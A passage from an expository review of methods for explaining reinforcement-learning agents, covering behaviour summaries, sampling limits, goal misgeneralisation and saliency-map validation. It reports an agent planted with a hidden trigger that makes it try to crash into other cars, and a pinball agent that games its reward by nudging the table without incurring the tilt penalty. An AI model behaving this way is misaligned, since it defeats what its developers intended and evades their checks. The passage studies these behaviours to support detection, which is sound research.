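With nine robots and seven tasks, these diagrams averaged 8 points and about 8 arrows, while a method that Boggess and colleagues adapted from single-agent research produced a graph with 534 points and 525 arrows. This comparison is unfair to the older method, because its graph covers 100 episodes and each new diagram covers only one. The 100 episodes all produced different diagrams, so a user who saw only one could misjudge what the team usually does.

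The interface for the user study dealt with this by listing the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, with a percentage for each, alongside a table of which robots did which tasks. Twenty people used both methods to answer questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new method and 3.1 with the older one, a significant difference. However, they rated the new method significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, even though they had learned how many questions they got right before giving their ratings.

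A second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it in certain conditions and what they do next. The answers separate what must happen from what may happen. For example, task A must be complete before two robots can do task C, and task B "may" need to be. People predicted the team's behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers adapted from single-agent research, which left out the uncertainty.

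The "must" in these answers is inferred from recorded episodes. If A came before C in all 100 simulations, the robots may need to finish A first, or they may do it first because it is usually closer. Someone could test this by starting the robots next to C with A unfinished.

### When several goals fit the same clips

Langosco and colleagues express the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour using Bayes' rule. For a trajectory τ and a possible goal R:

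p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × p(R)

Here p(R) is the probability of the goal before anyone watches the agent, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave this way. In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right are about equally likely to produce any given clip, so watching more clips doesn't favour either goal. A viewer who starts out thinking that the coin is the obvious goal will have no reason to change that view after a thousand ordinary clips.

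Moving the coin makes the clips informative, though not all of them equally. Suppose that a coin-seeker would get the moved coin 95 per cent of the time and that a right-runner would hit it by accident 55 per cent of the time. A viewer who starts with no preference between the two goals then sees one clip:

- **The agent gets the coin.** The probability that it is a coin-seeker rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or about 63 per cent.
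- **The agent runs past the coin.** The probability that it is a right-runner rises from 50 per cent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. A second miss on another level would raise it to nearly 99 per cent.

An agent that reaches the coin in a new place gives only weak evidence that its goal is the coin, because an agent with the wrong goal would often reach it too. The most useful situations are those where agents with different goals would very likely act differently, such as a level with the coin well away from the route to the end.

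An agent might also fail in a new situation without pursuing any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues therefore count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and its behaviour fits a model of agents with goals better than a model of policies without them. An agent that wandered at random after the coin moved would meet only the first condition. Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid world by calculating the probability of the agent's behaviour under each model. This is much harder for a large neural network. One way to estimate the probability of a behaviour given a particular goal would be to train new agents on each possible goal and see how they behave, which the researchers say is computationally intractable.

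Bayes' rule also compares only the goals someone thought to include. The yellow gem experiment separated colour from shape, but an agent that avoids red things, or one that likes gems, would also have chosen the gem. Ruling these out would take further tests, such as a choice between a yellow line and a blue gem. Knowing an agent's goal also doesn't establish how the agent pursues it. An agent that plans several moves ahead can make the same moves as one that has learned good habits, so the evidence for planning in agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban comes largely from probes of their activations.

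A useful test for the water-avoiding frog could be to start it on a log in the middle of the river, with a lily pad one jump away. A strategy read from an agent's behaviour is a hypothesis until someone puts the agent in a situation where its possible goals would lead to different actions.

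## When samples can stand in for running the agent

To start the frog on a log, a researcher needs a simulator, or at least an editable copy of the game. She can then put the agent in situations it would rarely or never reach by itself. She can run it a hundred times from the same log to see whether it always jumps and how often it drowns. She can also rewind to the moment before a jump, force a different move and watch what follows. Someone with only recorded clips can do none of this and will usually see each situation once.

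Most behaviour summaries depend on simulation, compressing many runs so that a person has less to watch. Amir and Amir's five HIGHLIGHTS clips, 200 states in all, came from 50 simulated games, and Huber and colleagues chose the clips for their 2021 study from a recorded stream of 10,000 steps per agent. DISAGREEMENTS can't work without a simulator. So somebody has usually run the agent many times already, and the question is whether a viewer can manage without the runs that the summary left out.

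### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose that an agent does something dangerous in a share p of its episodes, and that a viewer watches n complete episodes picked at random. The chance that the viewer never sees the behaviour is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, a viewer who watches five episodes chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) of missing it. The viewer would need to watch 299 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

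| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 5 episodes miss it | Chance that 50 episodes miss it | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 10 | 59% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 61% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 2,995 |

These figures flatter behaviour summaries, because a clip of 40 states shows only part of a game.

Not seeing a behaviour in the samples is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. If 50 random episodes pass without the behaviour, its true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, since at a rate of 5.8 per cent about one batch of 50 in every 20 would be free of it. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. Sequeira and Gervasio's water-avoiding frog never died in the river in 2,000 test games, so it probably drowned in fewer than 0.15 per cent of such games. But that limit applies only to games that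 begin the way those did, and the frog might drown every time if it started on a log.

A small sample also gives a poor estimate of how often an observed behaviour occurs. If two of five random episodes show the behaviour, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 5 to 85 per cent.

### Why selected clips can't give a frequency

Selecting clips by importance improves the odds of catching a rare event. Suppose an agent crashes in 1 per cent of its games and the moments before a crash have the highest importance scores. The chance that at least one of the 50 simulated games contains a crash is 39 per cent, and if one does, a HIGHLIGHTS summary will almost certainly include a crash. Five games picked at random would include one only 5 per cent of the time.

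However, readers can't tell from the summary how common crashes are. If one of the five clips shows a crash, they could take the rate to be 20 per cent. With 500 simulated games, there would be about five crashes, and the plain version of HIGHLIGHTS might fill the whole summary with them. Running more games makes the summary more likely to include crashes, but also makes it a worse guide to how often they happen.

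Selection can also hide failures. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouting agencies prepare, and note that those videos often show only a player's successes. They want summaries of agents to include failures too, but their method includes a failure only if the moment's importance, calculated from the agent's Q-values, is high enough.

A simple remedy is to print a count beside each clip, such as "this happened in 5 of 500 games". The developer has the recordings, so the only difficulty is defining the behaviour precisely enough for a program to count it.

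### Leading the agent somewhere unfamiliar

Counting doesn't help with situations that never occurred in the recordings. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deal with this by having a second policy lead the agent off its usual path:

1. The agent plays in its training environment until the program pauses it at a random point.
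2. An exploration policy takes control for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent to a state it would not normally visit.
3. The agent takes over again and plays to the end of the episode.
4. The viewer watches what the agent does from that state onwards.

An exploration policy that uses only legal moves finds new starting states that the agent can reach. Placing the agent directly in random states would be simpler, but many of these might be unreachable, and its behaviour there would be of little use. Ideally, the starting states would match those the agent will meet after training. Since nobody knows these in advance, Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states equally, though a developer with better information could favour the likely ones.

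They also set out which kinds of distribution shift the method should be able to handle:

| What changes after training | Should the clips help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | Yes | The exploration policy can take it there |
| The agent starts somewhere it could not have reached | Probably not | No clip can begin there |
| The surroundings change in a way that hardly affects the network's internal representation, such as a missing piece of wall | Yes | The agent should act as it did before |
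| The environment responds differently to actions everywhere | Probably not | The same starting state now leads to a different trajectory |
| The environment responds differently in a few places | Partly | The clips can't predict the change, but can show how the agent acts afterwards |

The CoinRun agents belong in the second row because the coin is at the end of every training level, no matter where anyone leads the agent.

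Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind of shift. Their environment had four connected rooms, and the agent had learned to reach a goal from one of them but usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten clips and then answered ten questions about the unfamiliar room. For each question, they had to pick the agent's continuation from three options. One of the wrong options came from a policy that always reached the goal, and the other came from a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

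People who had seen the agent in unfamiliar states were right 36.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for those shown clips of critical states and 4 per cent for those shown random clips of ordinary play. Each group had ten people, and the first did significantly better than the other two. But guessing would give 33.3 per cent, so even the first group learned very little.

The more useful result is that the other groups did worse than chance at predicting the agent's behaviour in the unfamiliar room, evidently because they had seen accurate samples of its ordinary play. Their clips showed a competent agent and never showed that room, so these participants presumably chose the continuation that reached the goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

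In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given start. Their accuracy was 69 per cent with the new method, 64 per cent with critical states and 63 per cent with random clips, and the differences were not significant. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right about 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three groups.

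This was also an easy setting for the method. The grid was simple enough that the researchers could write the exploration policy by hand. In a more complex environment, they would have had to train one, and it might have missed the states that mattered.

### Evolving a set of starting states

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, place the agent in new positions directly and search for the ones that produce the most varied behaviour. Their method, REACT, uses an evolutionary algorithm:

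1. The program picks ten random starting positions and encodes each as a string of bits.
2. It runs the agent from each position and scores the resulting trajectory.
3. It creates new positions by flipping single bits and by joining parts of two strings, then runs the agent from these as well.
4. It keeps the ten positions with the highest scores and repeats the process for 40 generations. The viewer sees the final ten trajectories.

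The score is higher for trajectories that differ from the others in the set. One part measures the distance in space to the nearest other trajectory. The other part compares how much of the environment the agent covers and its confidence, measured by the average probability it gave to the actions it took. A trajectory can therefore score well because the agent goes somewhere new, or because it is unusually hesitant or confident.

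Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on agents in two grid worlds, one with holes that end the episode, and on a robot arm at three stages of training. They deliberately stopped training the agent in the open grid early, so that it would both succeed and fail. They judged each set of trajectories by a measure called fidelity:

S = Σ (|τ| / |T|) × | R̄ − r(τ) |

Here r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory, and R̄ is the average absolute value of these totals. The weight |τ| / |T| is the trajectory's share of all the steps in the set. The table compares REACT with random starting positions and with a search that tried to maximise fidelity directly. The figures are averages over ten repetitions, excluding the most extreme results.

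| Agent | REACT | Search for fidelity | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 steps | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT scored best for the grid agents and the least trained arm, but random starting positions scored slightly higher for the two later versions of the arm. Altmann and colleagues explain that a mature agent behaves much the same wherever it starts, so there is little variety to find.

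"Fidelity" is a misleading name for this measure, which mostly reflects how much the rewards in the set vary. A mixture of successes and failures scores well, while ten equally successful runs score 0. The measure doesn't test whether anyone could predict the agent's behaviour from the clips. Oddly, searching for high fidelity produced lower fidelity than choosing positions at random in both grids. Altmann and colleagues ran no user study, so we don't know whether REACT helps people understand an agent.

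REACT can find behaviour that random starts miss. In the open grid, the agent stood still from some positions, and random sets did not always include one of these. REACT's clips of the fully trained arm also covered more of the workspace than random ones, which would help someone check that the arm succeeds from awkward positions. But ten clips chosen to be as different as possible will tend to make an agent look more erratic than it is. Since REACT places the agent directly in its starting state, some clips may also begin in states the agent would never reach.

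### Letting the viewer ask for a situation

Letting the viewer search a large library of recordings can also widen coverage. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that does this for a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. An expert first writes yes-or-no tests, such as whether the car is in lane 1 or behind another car, and the program applies them to every recorded frame.

The viewer then uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The program turns this into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. For example, a viewer might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, later stops being behind one, and finishes in lane 4:

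lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

F means "at some point", G means "from then on" and ¬ means "not". To find a match, the program reads through a recording until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then reads backwards to find where that clip begins. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less than generating the videos. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries, and a version for Frogger allows more than 10 billion.

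Users chose from menus because, in pilot studies, free-form requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for the program to use. Amitai and colleagues then tested the menus on 40 people recruited online, who matched queries to videos or written descriptions. After about ten minutes of training, participants did better than chance on all six questions and were right about 90 per cent of the time on four of them. Nearly all the mistakes came from ignoring the conditions on the middle of the clip or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

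A second study tested whether searching helps people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could look through 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five in the other group.

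The numbers are too small for a statistical test, and one of the system's designers sat with every participant. How people worked is more informative. One ASQ-IT user correctly suspected a combination of lane and position, and searched for cases with both. The user then searched for cases with another car below, without specifying a lane, and for cases in lane 2, without specifying a position. These searches help separate the possible explanations, because each explanation predicts the fault in different clips.

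The HIGHLIGHTS viewers had no way to do this. On an earlier task, which asked them to choose a trigger from four options, they relied mainly on whichever option appeared most often in the clips. This was a poor guide because the algorithm had selected clips for importance rather than to represent how often anything happened. Some viewers also complained that clips began too close to a crash to show its cause.

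ASQ-IT can only find behaviour that was recorded and that its menus can describe. One participant at first suspected that the trigger was a difference in speed between the cars, but the menus had no test for speed. An empty search result is also ambiguous, since the agent may be unable to do what the viewer searched for or may not have done it in the recorded runs. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) addresses that problem for teams of agents. Its method checks whether a requested sequence of tasks is feasible under the team's policy and, if not, explains why.

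### Records without a simulator

Sometimes nobody can run the agent. For example, a hospital may have records of past patients but no reliable simulator of how a new patient would respond to treatment.

Most of the methods for selecting, grouping and searching clips still work on stored runs if the agent itself made the decisions in them. Amir and Amir say that HIGHLIGHTS can easily be adapted to use stored runs. But with only stored runs, the developer can't create new situations, repeat a decision or see the result of a different action.

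Records of other people's decisions are less useful. A developer can feed each recorded state to the policy and see which action it picks, which is enough for an imitation summary of the kind Lage and colleagues tested. But if a doctor prescribed a different drug from the one the agent would have chosen, the rest of the record shows the effects of the doctor's choice. Even if the two agreed on 95 per cent of decisions, with disagreements scattered at random, they would agree throughout only 13 per cent of 40-step sequences. In the others, the record no longer shows the trajectory the agent would have produced after the first disagreement.

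Dataset Similarity Explanation relies on recordings, and it produced the training videos that helped people most in Towers and colleagues' goal-identification study. Given the agent's current observation, it finds a similar one from the agent's training and plays a video of what the agent did next. If Pac-Man is in a corner with a ghost approaching, for instance, the viewer might see an earlier game in which a ghost approached the same corner. The video suggests what the agent may do over the next few seconds without anyone having to simulate them.

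A recorded sample can stand in for running the agent only if the recorded and current situations are alike in the ways that matter to the agent. Two Pac-Man screens can be almost identical except that the ghosts are blue in one, which determines whether Pac-Man should chase them or run away. A similarity measure that treats all pixels equally could easily match these screens. The program can also return a closest match when no recording is close, so a viewer may be reassured about a new situation by a video of an old one. Showing the matched observation next to the current one would let people spot some of these errors.

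A video of a match from early in training shows what a less experienced agent did. To check whether it still shows what the finished agent would do, a developer can give the recorded observations to the finished policy and see whether it chooses the same actions, which doesn't require a simulator.

Even a well-matched video may fit more than one goal. Towers and colleagues found that viewers had the most trouble when strategies overlapped. When shown the agent rewarded for eating dots, viewers mistook it for the one that hunted energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers against 41). An agent clearing a corridor of dots may well run over an energy pill, so a short video of it could fit either goal.

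### Which tasks samples can support

Samples are often enough for choosing between two agents, as long as the clips show where the agents differ. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this choice with people who had just corrected an agent's mistakes. The agent had to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program proposed a new policy from a set of trained ones, and participants decided whether to adopt it. Different groups saw the old and new policies side by side on the same board as before, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received each update automatically.

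The boards with the largest difference made people significantly better at judging whether an update had helped, and less likely to assume that their feedback must have improved the agent. But finding the board with the largest difference requires both policies' scores on every board, so this sample can't replace simulation either. And if an update gains 6 points on one of 18 boards but loses 1 point on each of the others, the chosen board will make it look like a clear improvement even though the average score has fallen.

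Samples can also be enough to show that a behaviour exists or to suggest an explanation for it. A single clip of a boat circling a lagoon shows that the agent sometimes does this. In Amitai and colleagues' fault-finding study, four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group included the right trigger among their guesses after watching only two videos that showed the fault.

Confirming an explanation takes more, because it requires clips of the specific situations that would test it. Three of those five people later replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one because they couldn't call up the clips that would have shown which was right. A searchable library is enough if it contains those situations. Otherwise, someone has to run the agent again.

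A developer can't estimate how often an agent fails, or show that it almost never does, from clips alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, the developer needs about 3,000 random episodes without that failure. A program, rather than a person, can check these episodes, but someone still has to run or record them.

Samples are least reliable for predicting what an agent will do after a distribution shift. In Frost and colleagues' study, people who had watched only ordinary play did far worse than they would have by guessing. A developer who expects such a shift needs to run the agent under the new conditions, or in a simulator that reproduces them, before relying on any set of clips.

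## How saliency maps work and what tests of them found

In Amitai and colleagues' fault-finding study, people compared many clips to work out what triggered a car's odd behaviour. A saliency map, by contrast, covers a single frame. Researchers compute these maps in several ways, and different methods can produce very different maps for the same frame.

### One frame, four methods

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction, with a ghost to the left and a power pill to the right, and the game score appears below the maze. The Q-values for left, up and right are 0, 1 and 3, so the agent goes right.

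The simplest method takes the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel, ∂Q(s, right)/∂x. A pixel gets a high score if brightening it very slightly would change the Q-value a lot. This is fast, but the tiny changes it considers may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues found that the resulting maps were generally poor, and proposed blurring small regions of the frame instead:

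I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

S = ½ ‖ π(I) − π(I′) ‖²

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft round mask that is close to 1 at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. I′ is the original frame with one smudge. In the second formula, π is the list of scores that the network gives to the actions before it turns those scores into probabilities. The program squares the change in each score, adds the squares and halves the total. It repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80-by-80 frame needs 256 smudged copies.

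Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that this score counts effects on every action, including ones the agent didn't take. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into shares:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all the actions b. SARFA then combines two quantities. One is Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when part of the frame is hidden. The other is K = 1 / (1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the relative shares of the *other* actions have changed. K is 1 if they haven't changed at all. The final score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either quantity is low:

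S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The table applies three scores to the junction, using invented Q-values for when each object is hidden. The middle score, the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, is the one Iyer and colleagues used in their Pac-Man study.

| Hidden object | New Q-values (left, up, right) | Squared change, all actions | Drop in Q(s, right) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power pill | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
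| Score display | −2, −1, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ghost | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |

Hiding the score display lowers the estimated value of every action by the same amount, so the display can't explain why the agent went right. The squared change still ranks it highest, while SARFA gives it zero. Hiding the ghost only raises the estimated value of going left, so Iyer and colleagues' score misses the ghost completely. SARFA gives it less than half the pill's score, partly because K lowers the score of anything that changes the values of the other actions. That seems too low if one wants to know why the agent didn't go left.

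Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j ( q_ij / Σ_k q_kj ) R_j

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The program repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues explain in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that the pixel scores add up to the output, whereas a gradient shows only how the output would respond to a small change in the pixels.

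| Method | What the researcher needs | Work for each frame |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The network's weights | One pass forwards and one back |
| Blurring | The agent's action scores for altered frames | One forward pass for each smudge |
| SARFA | The Q-values of all actions for altered frames | One forward pass for each alteration |
| LRP | The weights, the activations in every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer | One pass forwards and one back |

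All four methods can work on stored frames, so a researcher who has the agent but no simulator can still make maps, though testing what the maps suggest is harder.

### Strategies read from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents and made separate maps for the actor and the critic. Their agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout beat human baselines.

The Pong agent won over 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and not the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploited the opponent's predictable movements.

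That may be right, but the blur covered the ball only in the latest frame, and the agent could have estimated the ball's position from its memory of earlier frames. Testing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would help to separate these explanations.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent fired at it, which Greydanus and colleagues interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, the critic's map highlighted the far left of the brick wall for about 70 frames. They interpreted this as a "tunneling mode", in which the agent digs through the wall so that the ball can bounce along the top of it.

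### A cue the researchers had planted

Greydanus and colleagues ran an experiment with "hint pixels" in which they knew in advance what the saliency maps should show. They encoded a strong agent's preferred action in each frame as the brightness of these pixels, at the top of the screen. One set of agents learned to copy the strong agent with these hints. A control set saw random values in the same place, so it had to use the game itself. Both sets reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps clearly differed between the two sets in all three games.

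They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each set, first without maps and then with them. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent. With the maps, 67.7 per cent named the hint pixels as what the other agent mainly relied on.

This is good evidence that a map can expose a crude shortcut. But every student saw the maps second, and no group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The hint pixels were also separate from everything in the game, which made a bright patch there much easier to interpret than one on a ghost or a wall.

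Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only for the planted cue. For an ordinary trained agent, nobody has an independent record of what the network used. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through. Its memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator on all 64 games they tested, and its workings are completely known. Researchers could use it to test whether a saliency method recovers a known mechanism. So far the demonstration is qualitative, and it can't confirm a map of a trained agent because the known mechanism is the console's, not the agent's.

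### Checking the maps against the network

When the correct answer is unknown, researchers can at least check whether a map depends on what the network learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced their agents' learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A faithful map should change a great deal in response. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed much less than those from most other methods when only the output layer was randomised, although that layer has the most direct effect on the decision. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers changed the formula to count only the chosen action, which supports Puri and colleagues' objection.

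Their other test starts with a frame in which every pixel is hidden. The program uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with the ones the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the agent's output recovers. They measured two outputs separately: the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and the "advantage", which reflects how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. They also hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average results for Pac-Man over 1,000 frames, where higher is better:

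| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

When the test hid pixels by turning them black, SARFA was best at finding what mattered for the choice of action, and covering parts of the frame with black squares was best at finding what mattered for the situation's value. When the test replaced pixels with noise, a random map beat all three methods on Q-value and two of them on advantage. SARFA did much better on the noise test when it also used noise to make its maps, but its results on the black-pixel test then fell to about the level of a random map. The way of hiding pixels shouldn't matter this much if hiding them only removes information.

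Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by giving 40 chess players 15 puzzles, with or without maps of the best move as played by the chess program Stockfish. Players solved 72.4 per cent of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.7 per cent with no map, 40.8 per cent with Greydanus and colleagues' maps, and 24.6 per cent with Iyer and colleagues' maps. (The paper's text describes the last of these as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its own figures.) Solving a puzzle with a map doesn't show that the map reflects how the program chose the move, because marking the pieces involved in the winning move is a useful hint either way.

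### Forty-six claims and three tests

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined what researchers conclude from saliency maps. Of the 90 papers it surveyed, 11 used the maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Every claim assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only 3 were supported by further experiments. Eight of the claims, including those about Pong, aiming and tunnelling, came from Greydanus and colleagues' paper, and none of the eight had this support.

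In the three exceptions, researchers checked their interpretations against the agent's behaviour. One group suspected that its Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised a route, so it put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent didn't collect it. The same group turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left even though this no longer worked. Another group's images suggested that a submarine agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen, and when the group ran the agent several times, it mostly died of suffocation.

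Other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that its agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Another described a racing agent that "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour follows. Researchers can then change the objects and check whether the rest of the claim holds.

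### Moving the tunnel

They did this with agents they had trained and Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. For each test, they made saliency maps using gradients, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, and Iyer and colleagues' method of hiding whole objects.

The first claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. In the game Atrey and colleagues examined, the tunnel was bright on the saliency map, as in earlier papers. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the bricks alone, and the bricks, ball and paddle together. The bright patch did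 not reliably follow the tunnel, so the tunnel's brightness evidently depended on its position on the screen.

This is strong evidence against interpreting the original map as a sign of a general skill at aiming for tunnels. The agent may still sometimes aim for one, since the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. It might have learned to keep hitting one part of the wall, which would make a tunnel there even if the agent had no general concept of tunnels. That would resemble the CoinRun agents, which ran to the right and reached the coin only because the coin was on that side.

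Using LRP maps across six training runs, Lapuschkin and colleagues also reported that Breakout agents come to focus on tunnels at the corners. They studied a different kind of agent, so Atrey and colleagues' result doesn't directly refute theirs. But maps of tunnels in the usual place can't show whether the agent would recognise a tunnel elsewhere.

### A displayed score and nearby enemies

The second case study used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tampered with the display in four ways:

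- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- changing it to a random number at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The agent earned less reward under every change, usually because it died earlier, so the score did matter, as the map had indicated. But the score's saliency followed much the same pattern as before, however badly the agent played, so someone who looked only at the maps would not have known that anything had gone wrong. For the object-based maps, the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were small, from 0.04 to 0.27. The text describes all but one of them as insignificant, while the appendix marks all but one as significant.

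The third claim came from watching the maps, in which enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance to each of five enemies over 1,000 frames and found little relationship between distance and salience in the object-based maps. In the blur-based maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers directly changed the enemies' distance from the player, the effect almost vanished and was significant for only one enemy. Something else that varied with distance during ordinary play had probably produced most of the pattern.

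### Changing pixels and changing the game

In an Atari game, the positions of the objects determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the agent's output. Blurring a ghost changes the pixels but not the state of the game, so the ghost can still catch Pac-Man.

The game could also never produce the smudged frame, so the agent has never had to learn what to do with it. The agent's output might change because the ghost is hard to see, or because the smudge looks like something else. Removing the ghost from the game produces an ordinary frame without a ghost. The researcher can then let the game continue and see whether the agent goes left.

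Editing the game can change more than the researcher intends. For example, moving Pac-Man away from a ghost to test the effect of distance also changes which pellets are nearby. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They prefer changes that keep the relevant concept intact, such as mirroring a board, but even a mirrored board may be unfamiliar to an agent that always digs on the same side. If the game can't be edited, a researcher can sometimes make the same change by redrawing the image, as long as the result looks like a real frame.

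### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are still useful for exploring an agent's behaviour, though poor for explaining it, so researchers should use them to suggest what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps this way with an agent that played Atari's pinball game better than people do. After long training, the agent's LRP maps focused on a few high-scoring switches and ignored the flippers. Following this hint, the researchers watched the games these maps came from and found that the agent was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely, without setting off the game's penalty for tilting.

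A saliency map can suggest something useful to check even if the map is unreliable. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents highlighted corridors but not ghosts. This prompted them to look at the reward, and they found that the agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. They could confirm this without relying on the maps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used saliency maps to examine an image classifier that recognised horses, then tested what the maps showed by editing the images. The maps were brightest on a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse". Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

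### Attention across training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make this use of maps systematic. They measure how much of the saliency falls on each labelled object, such as the ball or the bricks, and call this the agent's attention. For an object o, the measure is:

h(o) = average over frames of Σ R_k × R_o(k)

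R_k is how much neuron k in the last hidden layer contributed to the output, and R_o(k) is how much of that neuron's activity LRP traces back to the pixels of object o. The sum covers the neurons that account for 90 per cent of the relevance. Beylier and colleagues computed the measure on the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change had to come from the network. They also reproduced their main findings with other saliency methods and checked those findings against behaviour.

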